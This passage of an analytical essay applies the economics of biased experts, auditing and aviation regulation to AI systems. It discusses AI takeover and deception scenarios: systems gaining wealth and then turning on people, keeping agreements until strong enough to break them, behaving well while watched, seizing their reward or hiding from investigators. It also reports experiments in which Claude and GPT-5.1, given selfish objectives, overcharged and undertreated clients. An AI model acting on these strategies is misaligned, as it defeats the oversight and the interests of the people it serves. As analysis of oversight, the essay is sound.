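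Separating diagnosis from treatment has drawbacks. The client has to visit two experts, and the first may diagnose carelessly because he won't have to carry out the treatment. Separation is also impractical when diagnosis and treatment happen together, as in a difficult birth. Even an adviser who sells nothing can take secret payments from a seller.

### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

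Advice from an expert with a conflict of interest can still be useful. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an expert can credibly tell a client when both know he is biased and he faces no direct penalty for lying.

Suppose a roof needs between $0 and $10,000 of work, with every amount equally likely. The homeowner wants to spend exactly what the roof needs. The builder can see how much that is, but wants her to spend $1,000 more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the amount she spends and the amount that person prefers.

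The builder cannot credibly name an exact figure. If the homeowner believed him, he would add $1,000. If she allowed for that by taking off $1,000, he would add $2,000, and so on. But he can credibly say whether the damage is "minor" or "major" if they both understand "minor" to mean less than $3,000. She then spends $1,500 on minor damage and $6,500 on major damage, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the roof needs exactly $3,000, the builder would like her to spend $4,000, which is halfway between $1,500 and $6,500, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. If it needs less, he prefers $1,500, and if it needs more, $6,500, so he has no reason to lie.

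To find the dividing point in general, put the amount of work on a scale from 0 to 1, and call the bias *b* and the dividing point *x*. The homeowner spends x/2 or (1 + x)/2. At the dividing point the builder wants x + b, which must lie halfway between those two amounts:

x + b = (2x + 1)/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b

A bias of 0.1 gives a dividing point of 0.3, as in the example. The dividing point is above zero only if the bias is below 1/4. At a bias of 1/4 ($2,500) or more, the builder would call even a perfect roof badly damaged, so the homeowner learns nothing from him.

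Even two words reduce the homeowner's average squared error by 63% compared with knowing nothing. A builder with a smaller bias can be more precise. According to Dean's *Cheap Talk* (2017), n different messages are possible only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1, so a builder with a bias of $100 could use up to seven grades of damage.

The homeowner has to know the builder's bias to interpret his words. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model states this assumption and adds that economists have studied advisers whose bias is unknown. The lecturer also points out that a worse outcome is always possible, in which the client ignores the adviser and the adviser has no reason to say anything informative. A client who had no idea which way an AI system was biased, or by how much, could not tell what the system meant by "major".

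### Disclosing the conflict

Making experts disclose their biases is the obvious way to inform clients. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure with jars of coins. Some participants saw a jar briefly from a distance and estimated its value, earning more if they were accurate. Other participants, who could examine the jar closely, advised them.

When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for *high* estimates, they suggested about $20 if they did not disclose this and about $24 if the estimators knew. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off and their advisers better off.

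Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount what they said, or because they felt that exaggerating was fair once the estimators had been warned. The participants were also strangers playing a short game, whereas real advisers can often choose whether to accept a conflict. In later experiments by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who had to disclose conflicts tended to avoid them when they could, so disclosure may do more good by making experts embarrassed to have conflicts than by informing clients.

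### Duties of loyalty

The law is stricter with a *fiduciary*, someone who must act loyally for another person's benefit. Trustees and lawyers are fiduciaries, and courts treat doctors as fiduciaries in some respects. A fiduciary generally needs the client's informed consent to act with a conflict of interest, and permission to keep any profit made through the position.

John Moore was a leukaemia patient whose doctor removed his spleen and used its cells to develop a valuable cell line. In 1990, the Supreme Court of California held that Moore did not own the cells, but that a doctor must tell a patient about any research or financial interest that might affect the doctor's medical judgement.

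Tom Boardman, an English solicitor, used information he obtained while acting for a family trust to buy shares in a company. He acted honestly, and the trust, which also owned shares in the company, made money too. In 1966 the House of Lords still made him hand over his profit, less a payment for his work.

John Phipps, the beneficiary of the trust who sued, had to find out about Boardman's profit, but he did not have to prove that Boardman had harmed him. That is a great advantage over a negligence claim, because clients often cannot tell whether an expert's advice was bad.

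There is some evidence that these duties improve advice. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared annuity sales under different American state laws. They found that a fiduciary duty on brokers raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point.

### Advertising in chatbots

Chatbot developers have conflicts of interest too. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest paid version. It said that it would label the advertisements and show them separately from the answers, and that they would not influence the answers. It also promised not to show advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health.

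This is a way of separating the diagnosis from the sale inside one company, but users would struggle to check whether it works. If someone asks how to sleep better and the chatbot mentions mattresses before coffee, the answer could reflect the evidence on sleep or the money that mattress companies spend. Advertising could influence the answer even if nobody at the developer intended it to. If engineers trained the model to increase clicks or time on the site, it might learn to steer people towards advertised products.

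People are poor at noticing this kind of steering. Brian Jay Tang and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers, and tested it on 179 people. The participants struggled to spot the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. The experiment does not show how often commercial chatbots do this, but it suggests that users' complaints would not reveal it.

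Lawmakers already know how to deal with a company that wants money. For instance, they could ban advertising in medical advice or make developers hand over what they earned from the advertising. These measures would reduce the developer's temptation but would not deal with an AI system that had aims of its own.

### Knowing what the expert wants

All these tools depend on someone knowing what tempts the expert. A hospital that moves its surgeons to a salary assumes money was affecting their judgement. The homeowner can interpret what the builder says because she knows how much extra he wants her to spend. A court that confiscates a solicitor's profit assumes profit was the temptation.

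The assumption is usually good enough for people, because most experts want to earn money, keep their colleagues' respect and stay out of prison, whatever else they want. It occasionally fails. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients, nearly all without financial gain, so changing how he was paid would not have saved them.

Economists have written a lot about how to motivate agents whose principals cannot watch them, and some writers have tried to apply this work to AI. Economists mainly measure the problem by the *agency rent*, the amount an agent receives beyond what would be needed to get the work done if the principal could see everything.

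For example, suppose a project succeeds 80% of the time if the agent works hard and 40% of the time if he slacks, and the least he would accept for the extra effort is 10. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and cannot fine him for failure. Hard work raises his chance of a bonus by 40 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 25 to make up for his effort. If he works hard, he collects it 80% of the time and gets 20 on average. His agency rent is the difference between that 20 and the 10 he would have accepted.

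The economist Robin Hanson used this literature to criticise a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which people gradually lose control as AI systems pursue measurable targets instead of what people want, and some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Hanson argued that the scenario implied enormous agency rents, whereas the rents in economists' models are usually modest.

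When Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in 2020, Christiano told them that his scenario did not need enormous rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, become collectively rich, and only later use their wealth against people. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the literature supports the first part of this scenario, since agents who are hard to monitor do earn rents, but does not cover what agents do with the money. For example, if an employee bought a gun with his wages and shot his employer, economists would not count the harm as an agency rent.

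They also considered the older fear that an AI system might pursue its assigned goal in a disastrous way that nobody had foreseen. The rents would then be enormous, but the usual models exclude this possibility because they assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, said it would be easy to write a model without that assumption. In such a model, a principal who pays an agent to reduce carbon dioxide could end up paying it to kill everyone, if the principal did not know that this was a way to do it. The model would not help anyone judge how likely such an action was, because the economist would have included the action by assumption.

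Carlier and Davidson had other doubts about using this literature. After asking several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also change its results a great deal. And as the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong had objected to Hanson, most models assume that someone can enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would soon stop using AI systems if they could not hold them to their agreements. That seems too confident, because a system could keep every agreement until it was strong enough to break one safely.

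### Incomplete contracts

Even an enforceable contract cannot cover everything. In a 2018 paper, computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the instructions people give AI systems to such *incomplete contracts*. Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and its designer did not think to mention a vase in the way. The robot may knock the vase over, whereas a removal man would walk round it even though his contract doesn't mention it.

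He does so for reasons outside the contract, which fill its gaps. He knows that people value their belongings, he would be ashamed to break one, and a court would read a duty of care into the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some equivalent, and so will have to learn to work out what a community's norms and laws would require in cases the designer did not foresee.

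They also draw on a well-known result about workers with several tasks. Teachers paid only for test results will spend less time on anything the tests leave out, so a school may do better paying a flat salary. Similarly, strongly rewarding an AI system for the part of a job that people can measure may make it worse at the rest.

However, someone can know the norms without wanting to follow them. Even a dishonest removal man knows that he shouldn't break the vase. An AI system that predicted exactly what people would approve of could use those predictions to please them while they were watching.

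### Why training is not like paying a wage

Developers "reward" AI systems in training, but this differs from a pay scheme, which works on someone who already wants money. A hospital that changes a surgeon's pay gives her a reason to act differently without changing much about what she wants.

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the model. If an answer scores well, the program changes the model's internal settings to make similar answers more likely. The model does not have to want the number or even know about it, so this is more like breeding dogs than paying employees. A breeder who breeds only the calmest dogs in each generation will get calmer dogs, even though the dogs are not staying calm in order to be chosen.

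Training therefore helps create whatever goals a system has, but the reward does not determine what those goals are. Suppose developers reward a medical chatbot whenever doctors approve of its answers. The resulting system might try to help patients, try to impress doctors, or have an unrelated aim and give good answers because it expects this to keep it in use. All three would earn the same reward as long as doctors approved of all the good answers and no others. A trained model also goes on acting on what it learned after the rewards have stopped, whereas a surgeon's pay stops affecting her when she retires.

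An AI system might come to pursue reward as a goal in itself, which would make it more like a paid agent. It would also have reason to take control of the program that assigns the reward, much as a dishonest employee might alter the payroll.

### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law should let sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and sue to enforce them. Their aim is to make AI systems more like the agents that economists understand.

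They consider an AI system whose goals conflict with people's. Under current law, its owners can switch it off or retrain it if they discover the conflict. It gains nothing by behaving peacefully, so it has a reason to strike first if it can. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to act first too. Both sides would be better off leaving each other alone, but neither can rely on the other to do so.

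A promise to leave an AI system alone might not be credible. Salib and Goldstein think trade would work better, because it gives both sides repeated gains that they would lose by fighting. For instance, a company could pay a system to design drugs, and the system could spend the money on computing power for its own projects. The same reasoning applies to a garage owner who stays honest to keep his customers.

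The proposal is attractive because money is useful for almost any goal, so nobody has to know exactly what the system wants. But it requires the system to prefer what it can buy to what it could take. A system that wanted to make mathematical discoveries might be content to rent computers, but money would not satisfy one that wanted to control every computer in the world, because the owners would not all sell.

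Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein appeal to *comparative advantage*, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone who is worse. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because each hour she spends typing takes an hour away from surgery. But an AI system may be able to copy itself to do the typing. If the copy costs less to run than the secretary costs to feed, the system gains nothing by hiring him, and it might prefer to have the land that grows his food.

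The rights might also be hard to make credible. A system would have little reason to save money if a government could confiscate it in an emergency, or if the developer could retrain the system to want different things. It is also unclear who would own the savings if the system had a thousand copies or was replaced by a new version.

Even if the law solved these problems, owning property would make AI systems more powerful. A system with a large fortune would have more to lose by breaking the peace, but it could also buy more computers, hire more lawyers and gain more influence over the people who enforce the rules. Christiano's scenario begins with AI systems growing rich by doing useful work.

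## Regulators who know less than the firms they oversee

A government would struggle to control an AI system that had a fortune and its own lawyers, but governments already oversee rich, well-advised firms that know more than their regulators, such as aircraft makers and oil companies. A regulator cannot redo all of a firm's engineering, so it has to choose what to check itself and whom to trust about the rest.

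### Rules, tests and safety cases

A *prescriptive rule* specifies what a firm must build. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires neighbouring exits on each side of an airliner's cabin to be no more than 60 feet apart. An inspector can check that with a tape measure. But whoever writes the rule has to know which measurements matter, and a rule that suits one design may not suit the next.

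With a *required test*, the regulator leaves the design to the firm and checks the result. An aircraft maker has to show that a full cabin of people can get out within 90 seconds, in the dark, using only half the exits. Tests work badly if the product can behave differently during the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the official emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only while it was running. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. American regulators started asking questions only after outside researchers had measured the cars' emissions in ordinary driving.

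A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made oil companies write them after the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people. The firm knows its platform best, so it makes the argument and the regulator looks for flaws. This can work even for a design so new that nobody has written rules for it.

A firm preparing a safety case may start by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod that left over 40% of the listed hazards unresolved. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had raised no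 effective objection.

Some AI researchers want developers to write safety cases too. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues suggested that a developer could argue that its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that the developer's controls would prevent one, that the system would not try to cause one, or that other trustworthy AI systems judge it safe. Arguing that the system would not try requires evidence of its goals. This argument will matter more as systems become more capable, because fewer developers will be able to argue that their systems could not cause a catastrophe.

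### Letting the firm approve its own designs

Most regulators have too few experts even to read a firm's safety arguments. The FAA therefore authorises some engineers employed by aircraft manufacturers to approve designs on its behalf, a practice called *delegated certification*. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

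Delegation also lets people who understand the design make the decision, but their employer decides their pay and promotion. Under an older system, the FAA chose each of these engineers, and they reported to the FAA. By the time Boeing was designing the 737 MAX, it chose and managed them itself. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the roughly 1,500 engineers.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX was an update of a 1960s airliner, with larger engines that sat further forward on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres, the engines tended to push the nose up. To make the MAX handle like earlier 737s, so that pilots would need little retraining, Boeing added software called MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

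MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

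Under FAA standards, no single failure may cause a catastrophe. But Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed pilots would recognise and counteract the problem within about four seconds. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the simulation had left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off, which would have distracted the pilots.

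### What the FAA did not know

Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a minor feature that could move the tail by 0.6 degrees in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing let it act at low speeds too and move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known. By then the FAA had delegated most of the certification work, and Boeing's representatives approved the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

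Boeing also withheld information. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee concluded, as Good Morning America reported, that Boeing had avoided presenting MCAS as a new system in order to escape closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA staff who set training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of them.

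Some of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about problems and did not pass them on. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA sometimes failed to act on what it knew, so better information alone would not have been enough. Its managers had overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash came three months later.

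The inspector general also criticised the FAA's oversight, which matters because the committee's Democratic majority wrote its report and a reader might suspect political bias. According to AVweb, he found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. For example, the FAA's guidance did not adequately deal with new technology in an old design. A regulator that only checked that everyone followed the process would therefore have missed the problem.

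### What changed afterwards

Boeing rewrote MCAS so that it compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counteract. The FAA lifted its ban on the MAX after 20 months and required pilots to train for the problem in a simulator.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also gave the FAA a say in who may act as a manufacturer's representative, and prohibited managers from interfering with these representatives. The FAA may no longer delegate approval of a critical new feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

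These reforms did not solve everything. In February 2021 the inspector general found that the FAA still had no thorough system for overseeing Boeing's representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Investigators blamed Boeing's supervision of its factory and the FAA's failure to make Boeing fix repeated faults of this kind.

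### The safety record of airlines

The same regulator, using the same kind of delegation, has overseen one of the safest forms of transport in history. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that, worldwide, an airline passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes.

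Delegation explains at most part of aviation's safety record. Engines and navigation also improved greatly, and aviation has other safeguards that do not depend on the manufacturer's honesty. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally does not punish unintentional violations that they report promptly. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates independently of the FAA, so it can blame the FAA as well as the manufacturer.

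Reporting works only if people fully describe what happened. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down on another flight. The crew switched off the system that moved the tail and landed safely. But they did not record everything that had gone wrong or how they had dealt with it, and the next crew flew the aircraft without that information.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

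A regulator can also require firms to hire outside auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how to make such auditors honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain heavily polluting factories had to have their emissions audited every year.

Each factory in Gujarat chose and paid its own auditor, although the state's rules already looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for a false report. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

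Independent engineers remeasured the pollution at some of these factories. Auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The researchers took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four features:

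- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

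Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not due to auditors becoming more honest people.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty factories account for part of this drop, and giving their readings less weight reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the pollution limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

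The experiment could not show how much each feature contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together, though reports did become more accurate when the bonuses began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the features depend on one another. If factories chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would still get work. Without back-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor to lie. And an auditor whose fee did not cover the measurements would have to skip some.

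Back-checks can deter lying even if most readings are never checked. If the engineers had a 20% chance of remeasuring each reading, there was about an 89% chance that they would remeasure at least one of ten invented readings (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But back-checks work only if the second team can find out the truth, as the engineers in Gujarat could by using the same instruments as the auditors.

### Who audits AI developers

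Illinois is the first American state to require annual audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that train the largest models and have revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

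The auditor will check whether the company has published a plan for managing catastrophic risks and is following it. The company writes the plan itself and no state agency has to approve it, so a company with a weak plan could pass the audit.

The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prohibit the most obvious form of bribery, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. The Act gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, though the company can make them read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The state receives a redacted report, and the Act does not provide for anyone to repeat part of the audit.

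California passed two laws in September 2026. One, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may check whether AI systems comply with state law. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Under the other, SB 813, the state will designate expert organisations to assess AI risks, but developers don't have to hire one. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers may pay these organisations at market rates, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm. This may encourage developers to have an audit.

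The European Commission has stronger powers over *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce its demands for documents, test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come closest to Gujarat's back-checks, because the developer does not choose the examiner. But the Commission decides when to use them and does not have to test every model.

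Other commitments are voluntary. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Later that month, both signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but no court can enforce it.

| | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What access the auditor has | Who checks the audit |
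|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The developer | Whatever is reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Nobody has to repeat it; the state gets a redacted report |
| California | Usually the developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | The state can investigate auditors and remove them from the register |
| European Commission | The Commission | Documents, the model and its source code, on request | The Commission; EU judges can review its fines |
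| White House accord | Presumably the developer | No legal right of access | No legally required check |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Presumably the developer | Inside the company, on its terms | No legally required check |

Evaluators who work inside a company could learn much more than an auditor who visits once a year, but they might also come to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that good incentives can overcome at least some of this bias, so it matters who can dismiss the evaluators and whether anyone repeats their work.

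Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat system. It could charge developers a levy, use the money to pay auditors drawn by lot from an approved list, and have a second team repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. A draft federal bill would have the federal government license and oversee auditors, but developers would still hire them, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Drawing auditors by lot would achieve less if only two or three organisations could do the work, since each would expect to audit the same developers again. Independent investigations are also expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. METR also used a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. A central fund could have paid for the credits,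 and a model from another developer might have been less likely to share the agents' blind spots, though OpenAI's help does not show that METR's findings were wrong.

### What aviation had that AI lacks

Even an honest auditor needs a way to find out whether the product is safe. Aviation regulators could learn from decades of small failures, because a cracked part or a confusing display usually causes many minor incidents before it causes a crash. What engineers learn from one aircraft also generally applies to others of the same design.

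AI systems produce plenty of small failures too, but these may reveal little about the worst ones. A chatbot that invents a legal case, for example, gives no early warning of a system that waits for a chance to take control of its developer's computers. Such a system could also hide from investigators, which a cracked part cannot do. Developers replace their models every few months, so investigators may still be studying one when its successor goes on sale.

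The Illinois Act also requires developers to report the most serious incidents within 72 hours. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm, so the rule will not produce reports of near misses like those NASA collects. But developers must report when a model in real use deceives them to get around their controls and this greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. Such a report would be evidence about the model's goals, but developers can report only the deception they notice.

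Aircraft engineers also have a settled theory of how their product behaves. The law requires an airliner's wings to withstand 150% of the greatest load expected in service. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154% of that load. Its engineers had known roughly when that would happen because they understood how metal bends and breaks.

The same kind of understanding lets engineers estimate risks too small to measure. The FAA expects an aircraft system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can test an aircraft for that long. But if each of two independent sensors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. MCAS relied on one sensor, so Boeing could not use this calculation and had to count on the pilots instead.

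Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates and calculate how likely it is to betray its users. A regulator could ask the developer for a safety case, but the probability of betrayal in it would be a guess.

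## Market experiments with language models as the experts

Researchers can put a language model in a market where cheating is profitable and count how often it cheats. Two studies do this with the credence goods game that Dulleck and colleagues ran with students in 2011. As in that experiment, a solved problem is worth 10 to the client, the two treatments cost the expert 2 and 6, and a client who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

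### Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the seller

Alexander Erlei, of the University of Göttingen, published the earlier study in 2025. About 300 Americans played the experts and another 300 played the clients. They played online with new partners each time, so nobody could build a reputation. Roughly 600 more people played clients and knew that all their experts were copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Erlei instructed Claude to care only about maximising its own payoff, and told it that a real person would keep its earnings and that its choices would affect real clients' money.

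When neither liability nor verifiability applied, 66% of clients approached a human expert and 44–50% approached an AI expert. When liability applied, 77–78% approached an expert, whether human or AI.

The clients who avoided Claude when these protections were absent were right to, because it gave everyone the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Only 15–20% of the human experts overcharged, though about 30% planned to cheat at least one of their four possible clients.

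The table gives each market's total income as a percentage of the maximum possible. The AI experts in these markets had no guidance beyond the game's instructions.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| AI experts | 37% | 39% | 84% |

A market that everyone avoids would still score 27% on this measure, because each client would receive 1.6. So the AI experts' 37% is not much better than having no market. Even if every client had gone to Claude, the score would have been only 50%, because the cheap treatment solves half the problems.

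Liability made the AI experts as efficient as the human ones, but clients received 38% of the total income in the AI market, compared with about two-thirds in the human market. Claude billed every client 8, whereas the theory predicts 5.

Erlei also tried adding data to Claude's prompt, including 300 examples of the prices that human clients had accepted or passed over. With those examples and verifiability, Claude posted prices of 4 and 8, a markup of 2 on each treatment. Clients then approached it about as often as they approached human experts (67% and 66%). Claude would have earned the same from either treatment, but it still gave everyone the cheap one.

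Most of the human experts were honest. Claude had learned to price as they did but was not as honest, so equal markups misled clients who took them as a good sign.

### Letting clients see the objective

In another part of the study, Erlei gave about 300 human experts the option of letting Claude choose their prices and treatments. Sometimes Claude's objective was fixed as maximising the expert's payoff. At other times the expert could choose from four objectives, including maximising the expert's own payoff, maximising the expert's and client's total payoff, and pursuing only fairness between them.

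A large majority delegated, and more did so when they could choose the objective. A small majority of those who chose an objective picked one that took the client's payoff into account.

All 610 clients in this part saw the experts' prices and which experts had delegated. About half of them also saw what objective Claude had. These are the efficiency figures with neither rule in force:

| | Clients saw the objective | Clients did not see it |
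|---|---|---|
| Expert chose the objective | 74% | 52% |
| Objective fixed as the expert's payoff | 52% | 51% |

Disclosure worked by changing which experts clients picked. When experts had chosen the objectives and clients could see them, the share of clients choosing a selfish AI expert fell from 53% to 11%, and the share choosing one that maximised the total payoff rose from 20% to 58%.

Clients who could see only prices had favored the selfish version of Claude, which charged 3 and 5, over the total-payoff version, which charged 4 and 8. But the selfish version would bill a client 5 for a treatment that worked half the time, so she would gain nothing on average. The total-payoff version would leave her with at least 2 if it solved her problem.

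When every AI expert was selfish, disclosure reduced the share of clients who approached any expert from 70% to 56% and left efficiency almost unchanged. Disclosure made no significant difference under liability, where clients had less need to know the expert's goals.

The disclosure was true because Erlei made it himself. Unlike experts in a real market, the experts had no reason to pick an objective to impress clients, because they did not know that clients might see their choices. With neither rule in force, experts earned the most when Claude had a selfish objective and clients could not see it, so a dishonest expert would advertise a generous objective and give Claude a selfish one. Erlei recognises this and expects clients to dismiss such claims unless a regulator enforces them.

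An expert's behaviour could surprise a client even if the client had been told the expert's true objective. In simulations where Claude played both sides, experts instructed to care only about fairness still undertreated about half the big problems under verifiability. Experts instructed to maximise the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time under liability. Overcharging does not change the total, so this was consistent with their instructions, but a client told that the expert would "maximise our total payoff" might have expected an honest bill.

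### GPT-5.1 on both sides

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both the experts and the clients. The experts and clients interacted once in some markets and for 16 rounds in others.

In the single-round markets, the client agents paid little attention to incentives. Under verifiability, selfish experts posted average prices of 5 and 9. The markups were equal, so a client who believed the theory would have expected honest treatment and a gain of 3, but no client came. Experts with no stated objective posted 4 and 7, which gave them a reason to undertreat. A client who noticed this would have expected to gain 1, less than the 1.6 she could get by staying away, yet every client came. Both kinds of expert planned to undertreat, so the clients avoided a bad deal with the selfish experts but accepted one with the others.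 Erlei and Meub conclude that the clients looked mainly at how high the prices were.

Over 16 rounds, experts cut their prices and most clients joined the market. The next table shows how often experts gave the cheap treatment to a client with a big problem. The students' figures come from the 2011 experiment. In every column, clients could choose among experts, and with "reputation" they could also recognise experts they had dealt with before.

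| | Neither rule | Reputation | Verifiability | Verifiability and reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Changing one sentence in the prompt therefore had a far larger effect than reputation or verifiability did. The students, whose motives varied, fell in between.

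The kinder objectives had drawbacks. Experts whose only objective was fairness gave the expensive treatment to 25–39% of clients with small problems, because this made the expert's and client's payoffs more equal. Experts who maximised the total payoff charged so little that each expert lost about 1 per round when clients could not verify the treatment. A firm could not run such an adviser for long without a subsidy.

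Reputation had mixed effects. When neither rule was in force, it reduced planned undertreatment by about 6 percentage points among experts with no stated objective and had no clear effect on selfish experts. Among experts who cared about fairness, reputation increased planned overtreatment by about 22 points without verifiability but reduced it by about 29 points with verifiability.

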